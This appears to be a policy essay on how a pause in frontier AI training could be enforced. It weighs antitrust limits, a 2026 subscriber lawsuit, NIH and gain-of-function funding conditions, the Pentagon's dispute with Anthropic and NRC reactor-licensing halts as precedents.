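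A court then asks what the agreement restrains. Judges treat some deals between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without further inquiry. They weigh most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs show harm to competition, the defendants point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. AI companies compete largely on how fast their models improve, so a pact to delay better models could be illegal under either approach.

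Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI companies to hold back development from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. The US Justice Department has also sued over slow innovation. In 1969 it accused the main American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it.

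AI companies could argue that they are closer to an industry body that sets safety standards, which courts often allow. This defence would be more convincing for a shared test of whether a model helps people make weapons than for a shared limit on how fast companies may improve their models, though the limit would work more like a moratorium.

### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they reached this agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the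 others endorsed it. They also allege that coordination had begun to take shape with the July statement. They say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements between companies. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to deals between powerful companies is itself dangerous.

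Proving an agreement may be difficult. The public statements of 12 September did not set a date, a limit on training or a way to verify compliance, and praising a competitor's essay is not obviously a promise to follow its recommendations. Private talks could matter more. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the *Financial Times*, describes discussions among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about common standards, outside evaluation and an industry-funded supervisory body. Such talks are not inherently illegal, but plaintiffs would want to know whether anyone discussed the speed of development.

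No ruling, settlement or dismissal had been publicly reported by early December 2026, so the case appears to be at an early stage. Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more cautious, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their damages. The companies can defend themselves by showing that they never agreed on anything definite, but a joint halt would need definite terms to bind anyone.

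### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his September essay, asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said officials would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety.

Both views may be right, since they seem to concern different things. A company can admit evaluators or adopt a published standard without anyone's permission. An agreement between companies on how fast to advance is much riskier legally. Even a waiver from the executive branch might not protect it, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but cannot stop subscribers from suing. Full protection would probably require an act of Congress.

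Prospects for an antitrust exemption are uncertain. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions a bill that Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, backed in July, but describes its exemption as covering the exchange of information about threats, which is much narrower than a slowdown would require. Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether a safety slowdown is ordinary cooperation that existing law can handle or needs special protection.

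### Too small, or self-serving

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, thinks the November pledges are almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that loss by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks it would have been more accurate to say the car slows to 85.

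The sum leaves out the six-week wait, which Amodei presented as an experiment and a small first step. He wants the law to impose a longer wait on every developer. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors must too. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

Amodei argues that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could build AI safely. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, made a version of this case with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and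 a 60% chance when a competitor does, then by stopping alone Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The result depends on what competitors would do next. Häggström favours a strategy that its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", in which a company's sudden withdrawal would alarm governments and the public into action. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and Dearnaley's other numbers are kept, stopping alone would need at least a 57% chance of causing that slowdown to be the better choice. That threshold would be much lower for someone who thinks Anthropic is no safer than its competitors. Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures, and the disagreement is largely about them.

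Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts the strategy behind the pledges. Amodei calls it a "race to the top," in which Anthropic gains staff and customers by adopting a responsible practice and competitors then copy it. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into a race for speed as well as a race to the top, and that its safety practices are too weak to make up for the extra speed.

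Other critics, including David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suspect that the companies want rules that will protect them from smaller competitors. The Korean report cites *Financial Times* figures showing that OpenAI's spending on lobbying the US federal government roughly doubled from a year earlier to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's roughly tripled to $3.53 million. President Trump has raised almost the opposite objection, asking why the companies want regulation that could bankrupt them.

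Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. The suspicion of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. Expensive compulsory tests could well favour large companies, but a company that really delays its own next model by six weeks is unlikely to be doing so to disadvantage smaller competitors.

### How much of the 1974 mechanism carries over

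The opinion of colleagues has the clearest counterpart in AI. Companies compete for a limited number of researchers, and Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests some practices spread. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and there is little sign that reputation alone can make a company give up a lead.

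The other pressures on the biologists are weaker or absent for AI developers. Suppliers of chips and computing time profit when developers use more, and no public funder dominates the industry as the NIH dominated molecular biology. Developers can also benefit from their work without publishing it.

Each company's executives and board control any voluntary pause. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can weigh its mission against profit, but since November it has also had public shareholders. A company can halt only its own training and releases, so its restraint does not stop Meta, a Chinese developer or a newcomer. Training continues unless someone acts to stop it. The 14-day wait is a small exception because it begins by default, but it also ends by default, whatever the company has learned by then.

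Evaluators and whistleblowers are the most likely to discover a breach, and the immediate consequences would be embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some staff. Anthropic's stock market listing may add a legal risk, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important. But they would be suing over the false statement rather than the training, and a company that openly cancels its pause, as Anthropic openly withdrew its commitment in February, has not misled anyone.

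## Government money as a lever, in biology and in AI

An AI company that pauses its own training can resume whenever it likes, but a scientist who accepts a government grant must follow the funding conditions the agency attaches to it. Fredrickson recalls that American academics had long suspected they would lose their independence if they took federal money. They set this suspicion aside after the Second World War, when federal grants paid for a huge expansion of basic research, and for three decades the government interfered little in what they studied. In June 1976 the NIH, then directed by Fredrickson, made the safety scheme from Asilomar a condition of its grants.

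### How the NIH Guidelines worked

Under the NIH Guidelines, a biologist who wanted to join DNA from different organisms worked out which containment level the experiment needed and described it in the grant application. The university then signed a memorandum certifying to the NIH that the laboratory met the rules. It also appointed a local committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, to check facilities and procedures. Compliance was a condition of the grant, so the NIH could suspend or end it if anyone broke the rules. A national advisory committee advised the NIH on harder questions, such as which weakened bacteria and plasmids were safe enough for which experiments.

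This let a small staff in Maryland oversee laboratories across the country, because the universities did most of the checking. The universities had more reason to check carefully after the NIH revised the rules in 1978. An institution that took any NIH money for recombinant DNA research then had to apply the rules to all such research on its premises, whoever paid for it, so other laboratories there could lose their grants if one was careless.

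This stopped work by default for anyone who needed the money, because the NIH did not pay until it had the paperwork. But the NIH withheld only money, so a privately funded scientist at an institution without NIH support could lawfully do an experiment that the Guidelines prohibited.

### Two breaches

One breach came in early 1977, during the race to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat gene into bacteria using a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid, but the agency's director had not yet certified it. When the laboratory's heads learned this, the group destroyed the material, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced its success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

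The university learned of the breach through a rumour, and *Science* made it public in September. Senators questioned William Rutter, one of the laboratory heads, at a hearing in November. The breach set the group back some weeks and somewhat damaged its reputation, but the group kept its grants. The NIH had certified pBR322 in July, so by the agency's standards the experiment had probably endangered nobody.

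Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, committed a more serious breach. He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by adding a healthy gene to patients' bone marrow cells. A university committee that protects human subjects had been considering the plan for more than a year. In July 1980, before it ruled, Cline treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. The committee then rejected the plan. Cline had also used recombinant DNA, although he had led the hospital in Jerusalem to expect that he would not.

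The *Los Angeles Times* reported the experiments that October. An NIH inquiry found in 1981 that Cline had violated both the rules on human subjects and the Guidelines. He gave up his post as division head and lost part of his federal funding, and the NIH sent its findings to the reviewers of his later applications.

Neither the signed memorandum nor the local committee stopped these experiments. Rumour and reporters exposed them, as they might have exposed a breach of the voluntary moratorium, but now somebody had the power to punish a breach. The condition also applied abroad. A Californian law would not have covered what Cline did in Naples, but the NIH could penalise an American grant-holder for it.

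### The pause of 2014

The Guidelines mostly governed how scientists did their work. In 2014 the government again used its control of funding, this time to halt a type of research altogether. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Scientists could still study natural strains, run computer models and work on isolated genes that did not produce a live virus. The head of a funding agency could make a written exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

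Officials had less control over work that they were already funding. In an FAQ published that November, the U.S. government (2014) explained that it had stopped the affected work under contracts, but that the pause was voluntary for work under grants. Under a contract, the government buys research for its own purposes and can normally order the supplier to stop, whereas a grant supports the scientist's own project on terms that both sides accepted at the start. Grantees still had a reason to comply, because most NIH grants pay out a year at a time and a scientist who carried on would soon have needed the agency's money again.

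The NIH asked the leaders of 18 projects to assess whether the pause applied to them. It soon exempted seven projects, including attempts to develop mice for MERS research. Officials had expected a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted until 19 December 2017. That day, the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them. It later used the procedure to approve new H5N1 work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments on ferrets had led to the voluntary pause of 2012.

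The definition depended on what a scientist could reasonably expect to happen, so whether the pause applied to an experiment depended largely on the scientist's own forecast. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that shared its grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. They accepted that it did not, provided that EcoHealth told them immediately if a hybrid grew much better than the original virus. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with a hybrid had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in a 2018 progress report. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, for this and other failures. The penalty was severe for a group that depends on grants, but it came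 about seven years after the disputed report.

### A missed deadline that prolonged a halt

President Trump ordered a broader halt on 5 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), he gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy on risky pathogen research. He told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In a follow-up notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, the agency ended its support for some foreign projects and suspended the rest, including collaborations it did not fund.

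The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025, but the replacement policy did not appear until 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. One passage of the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to laboratories, and another gives them 180, so the guidance is due in either November 2026 or January 2027. The suspension continues until the guidance and a new review board are in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page lists the affected projects as still paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

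The missed deadline prolonged the halt, although missing a deadline usually weakens a rule. The money had already stopped, and only a further decision could restart it. The delay hurt the scientists. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the new policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage all research on infectious disease.

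The new procedure builds on the 1976 design. A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal could produce any of seven dangerous results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or evades a vaccine. A local committee of at least five experts weighs the risks of doubtful cases, and an official at the institution certifies the application. A single national board then advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. If an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

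The government has also tried to make violations easier to detect, a weakness of earlier rules. The national board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists deny that their work is risky. Violators may lose their current funding and up to five years of future federal money for life sciences. Each award must also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act. A recipient who knowingly certifies compliance falsely could then owe three times the government's losses, and a colleague who exposes the fraud in court can keep a share of the money. This gives insiders a strong reason to speak up, though how well it works will depend on guidance that agencies were still due to write.

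### Laboratories without federal money

None of these halts was binding on laboratories that received no federal money. In 2014 the government only encouraged privately funded researchers to join the pause. In 2025 Trump told the science office to develop a strategy for privately funded research. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous work would require further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the government left private research to a working group.

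The policy reaches slightly beyond federally funded work. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also report its privately funded experiments of this kind every year. An institution that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to set up its own reviews and warned that not doing so may count against it if it seeks a federal grant or contract. A company that wants no federal grants or contracts can ignore the warning. Federal law separately controls who may possess certain dangerous microbes, whoever pays for the work, but it covers listed organisms rather than a type of experiment.

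Congress had faced the same gap in 1977, as companies began to use recombinant DNA. That March, a federal committee concluded that no existing law clearly covered all the research and recommended a new one. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research, and Representative Paul Rogers wanted to give the job to the health department. More than a dozen bills failed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and growing evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive in the human gut made the danger seem less urgent.

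The government therefore relied on persuasion. The NIH let companies register their safety committees and submit projects for review, with protection for trade secrets. Eli Lilly asked for permission to grow insulin-making bacteria in batches larger than the ten-litre limit, although no law required it to. In early 1977 the patent office briefly offered faster decisions to applicants who declared that they followed the Guidelines. Companies had practical reasons to cooperate, since they wanted to avoid legislation and would need Food and Drug Administration approval to sell a drug. An AI company needs no comparable approval to sell its product.

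Some local governments went further. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to postpone the riskier experiments, and appointed a board of residents, few of them with scientific training, to study the experiments. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH rules with some additions. In February 1977 the council made those rules law for everyone in the city, with a fine of $200 a day for violations and the power to close a laboratory.

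The ordinance covered universities and also private companies, which the NIH's condition could not reach. A company could still avoid it by moving to the next town. But the industry did not leave, and the biotechnology company Biogen set up in Cambridge a few years later. The ordinance let companies proceed under clear rules, which some may have preferred to a hostile neighbourhood. A ban would have given them a much stronger reason to leave.

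### How little of frontier AI the government pays for

The NIH paid for most American molecular biology in the 1970s, but the federal government provides only a tiny share of the money for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling that summer. If all four reached the ceiling, the Pentagon would pay $800 million over roughly two years.

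Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The four Pentagon agreements would be worth about a thousandth of that per year. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power that others build. But the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost about 175 times as much as Anthropic could earn from its Pentagon agreement.

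Civilian agencies pay even less. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to the federal government for $1 per agency. The companies presumably wanted future sales and the credibility of having the government as a customer. Losing either would hurt them, but they don't rely on either to fund training runs.

The cloud companies have more federal business to lose. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years. But that maximum, for all four companies combined, is only about a quarter of the cost of New Carlisle.

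### Land, electricity and research computing

The government can also attach conditions to the land it leases. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres and power plants. Its leases could prohibit tenants from running training jobs above a compute threshold during a moratorium, and tenants would find it hard to move their chips elsewhere quickly to avoid the restriction. But most AI data centres are on private land, and a developer that disliked the clause could build there instead.

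Electricity looks like a stronger lever, because a data centre cannot run without it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, agreed in 2024 to supply 150 megawatts for xAI's supercomputer in Memphis. Cutting off that supply could interrupt work there within seconds. But xAI had already been running the site partly on its own gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Most data centres also buy their power from private utilities. Even a public utility usually cannot disconnect a paying customer just because officials disapprove of what the customer computes, so it would probably need new legal authority.

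Public research computing would be the easiest to withdraw and would matter least. In 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme that gives university researchers access to computing power and AI models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to it. If the government closed the programme, academics, including some who study AI safety, would lose that access, but the companies would keep their chips.

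Public support also comes as tax relief. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up about $930 million in sales tax on their equipment in the 2023 fiscal year. A state could limit such an exemption to companies that obey a moratorium. Losing the exemption would raise the price of new chips by several per cent, but a company that expects to lead the industry might willingly pay that.

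### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to use its position as a customer to make Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, drop restrictions. The aim was the opposite of a safety halt, but the attempt is still the best available test of how far the government can influence such a company through its spending.

According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that its models were not reliable enough for such work.

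On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide its services. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department also cancelled its contracts with the company, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

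Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more revenue than Anthropic's original Pentagon agreement was worth. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the ceiling of that agreement.

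Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from having unrelated dealings with the company. She also stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

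Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the company lost in Washington on 25 September, when a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law passed in 2018. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, so it could limit how the military uses it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that Congress had been concerned with sabotage and deception, and that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was doing neither.

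On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page listed it as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

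The pressure did not make Anthropic give up its two restrictions, and there is no sign that it interrupted a training run. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ultimatum expired, the company announced its Mythos model. By November it had sold shares to the public. The case is an imperfect test of such pressure because Judge Lin's injunction suspended the most damaging measures after a month. But the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, so some of the pressure continued throughout.

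The government was also a customer that wanted Anthropic's models. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos in April. Agencies that rely on frontier models will find it hard to punish a developer for training a better one.

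One company's refusal on a matter of principle may not predict how others would respond. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Some developers might accept a minor condition, such as sharing safety tests before a sale. A moratorium would be a much greater sacrifice, because they would be giving up progress on the products that nearly all their other customers buy.

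### Conditions that reach beyond the funded work

Since the government buys so little from AI companies, a funding condition could stop a training run only if it covered work the government does not pay for. For example, an agency might refuse to buy any product from a company that trains a model above a compute threshold during a moratorium. The US Constitution limits such conditions, most clearly where they affect speech.

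The main case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. The Court held that the government may decide what its programme pays for and require recipients to spend the money accordingly, but may not use the money to control what they say outside the programme.

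The government has more freedom to attach funding conditions about conduct than about opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Court upheld a law under which a university could lose federal funds if its law school kept military recruiters out. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required equal access directly, so it could also make access a condition of funding. A limit on the size of training runs looks more like a rule about conduct than about opinions. A developer would probably reply that building a language model is a form of expression, and American courts have not settled that question.

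If that argument failed, the condition might well be lawful, but it would be a roundabout way to act, because Congress could restrict training directly with a law that also binds companies with no federal contracts. The condition would mainly appeal to a president who wanted to act without Congress. But agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and a court could reject the condition for that reason. In the dispute with Anthropic, Judge Lin rejected Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business partly because he had no power to impose it, and she treated it as an attempt to govern rather than a choice of supplier.

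The D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, could support using contracts to enforce a pause, if it survives. The majority accepted that the department could exclude a company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. A future administration could try to make a pause in training such a term. But under the 2018 law it would still have to show a risk to the government's own systems, and it would be hard to argue that a large training run the government had not paid for posed such a risk.

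### Public money under the six tests

| Test | Research grants in biology | Federal contracts and supplies in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Funding agencies, often on instructions from the White House | Agencies that buy AI, lease land or sell power |
| What it withholds | Most of the money for the work | A small share of revenue, and some land and electricity |
| Whom it reaches | Recipients, and often everyone at their institution | Contractors and tenants, until they leave |
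| What happens if nobody acts | New projects wait for money | Training continues on private money |
| How breaches come to light | Self-reporting, local committees, rumour and the press; since 2026, audits as well | Checks on government work, which need not cover other training |
| What a breach costs | The grant, and up to five years without federal funding | The contract or lease, and perhaps future sales |

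The fourth row explains most of why government money is a stronger lever in biology than in AI. If an official does nothing, a biologist goes without a grant, but an AI company still has everything it needs.

The balance could change if developers came to need public money. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing for data centres. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want such guarantees. Before guaranteeing any loans, a government could demand the right to halt training. But it would then share the lenders' interest in keeping the data centres busy, since a long halt could leave taxpayers with the debt.

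## Reactor licensing

A company that builds a nuclear power station entirely with private money can ignore conditions attached to federal grants, but it still needs a federal licence to build and operate the reactor. The law forbids unlicensed reactors and only the regulator can license them, so the regulator can impose a moratorium by not issuing licences. American regulators have stopped issuing them at least three times, for a year or two each time.

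### The ban and its exceptions

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private industry. *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), part of the U.S. Code, prohibits any person in the United States from making, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a reactor without a licence. The ban covers private utilities spending shareholders' money as well as the federal Tennessee Valley Authority. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both issued the licences and promoted the industry. Congress then gave licensing to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), headed by up to five commissioners.

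The NRC must refuse a licence if it believes granting one would harm national defence or public health and safety. It does not have to prove that the reactor would have an accident. Applicants must be equipped to meet its safety standards and must agree to give it technical information. A licence lasts at most forty years, though the NRC can renew it.

Under the traditional two-step procedure in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a company first applies for a construction permit, and the agency must hold a public hearing before granting it. When the plant is finished, the agency checks that the company built it as promised and that it will run within the rules before issuing an operating licence. The Tennessee Valley Authority received a construction permit for its Watts Bar 2 reactor in January 1973 and an operating licence in October 2015, after suspending construction several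 times. Lochbaum (2015) explained in *NRC Issues Operating License for Watts Bar Unit 2* that the operating licence allowed the utility to load fuel.

The second step gives the regulator another chance to stop a dangerous plant, but it can also leave a company unable to run a reactor it has spent billions of dollars on. In 1992 Congress allowed the NRC to combine the two licences. The agency now lists in advance the tests that the finished plant must pass, and confirms the results before start-up. Anyone who objects at that stage must show that the plant fails a specific test. A new reactor still stays off by default, but opponents have fewer grounds for blocking it.

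Reactor fuel needs its own licence. The U.S. Code requires authorisation to own, receive or transfer "special nuclear material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The NRC must refuse authorisation if it finds an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. A company that finished a reactor illegally would therefore also need a fuel supplier willing to break the law.

The NRC cannot delay forever. Under the Act, it "shall" issue an operating licence once it has made the required findings on a finished plant, unless someone has shown good cause for refusing. Courts can also force it to resume a review. In August 2013, a federal appeals court ordered it to continue reviewing an application to build a permanent store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The NRC had shelved the application, saying that it lacked the money to finish the review, but it conceded that it had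 $10.4 million to start, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Freezes Final License Decisions, Court Prolongs Yucca Mountain Saga*.

### Inspectors and penalties

The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors have offices on site, and the owner must give them immediate access to the plant. The evaluators at Anthropic also have desks and badges, but only with the company's permission.

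If inspectors find a serious problem, the agency can suspend or revoke the licence. It can do so if the owner broke a rule or lied in the application, or if the agency learns something that would have justified refusing the licence. After revoking a licence, it can take back the fuel. In cases of extreme importance to safety or defence, it can seize the fuel or run the plant itself before the usual legal procedures, though it must pay for using the plant.

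Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against a company that has broken the law or is about to. The NRC can also impose fines. The U.S. Code's *Civil Penalties* caps these at $100,000 per violation, a limit the agency raises for inflation, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Anyone who wilfully runs a reactor or holds its fuel without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Code.

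### The halt around the Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC interpreted this duty narrowly. According to NRC's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, the AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if someone raised them. It feared that a fuller review would delay reactors.

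Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 an appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC could have appealed, but its new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted to improve its reputation and persuaded his colleagues to accept the ruling. This angered utilities with nearly finished plants. The AEC now had to do a full environmental review of every plant the ruling covered, including many for which it had already made licensing decisions.

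By the start of 1972, the AEC had 65 pending applications for 97 reactors and had issued no construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, describes a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972 and blames the Calvert Cliffs ruling. But a halt of that length must have begun around the end of 1970, more than six months before the ruling. Reviews were already taking longer as applications increased sharply, so the ruling seems to have prolonged an existing delay.

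The halt also stopped less construction than these numbers suggest. The magazine Resources reported at the time that the AEC had partly suspended construction in only a few cases. In November 1971, the AEC let work continue at Calvert Cliffs itself. Companies with construction permits could generally keep building while they waited for permission to operate. By the end of 1973, the United States had 199 nuclear plants operable, under construction or under contract.

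### The halt after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. In reply to a letter about new plants, the NRC explained that it had stopped licensing them until it could develop better safety criteria. It no longer trusted its own standards for deciding whether to license a plant. No court had ordered it to stop, and it had not found any particular plant awaiting a license to be unsafe.

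The agency resumed licensing in stages. In early 1980 it let three reactors load fuel and begin tests at low power, when a reactor produces much less heat and an accident would be less severe. In an April status report, the NRC (1980) predicted that it would issue three operating licences by the end of September and six more in the following year. It did not expect to finish reviewing any construction permit in either period. In August 1980 the North Anna 2 reactor in Virginia received the first full-power licence since the Three Mile Island accident.

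Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor was out of service for refuelling at the time of the accident. The NRC ordered the owner to keep it shut, and the owner then had to persuade the agency to allow a restart. The agency did not allow one until 1985.

### The waste halt of 2012 to 2014

In 2010 the NRC adopted a rule stating that reactor sites could safely store used fuel for at least 60 years after a plant's licence ended, and that a permanent underground store would be available "when necessary". The rule let the agency leave the subject out of its environmental review of each plant. New York, three other states, environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community challenged the rule.

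On 8 June 2012, in *New York v. NRC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's waste confidence rule. The court found that the NRC had not considered what would happen if no permanent storage site for used fuel ever opened, and had not properly examined the risk of leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep that fuel. Ten days later, 24 environmental and anti-nuclear groups asked the NRC to suspend final licensing decisions.

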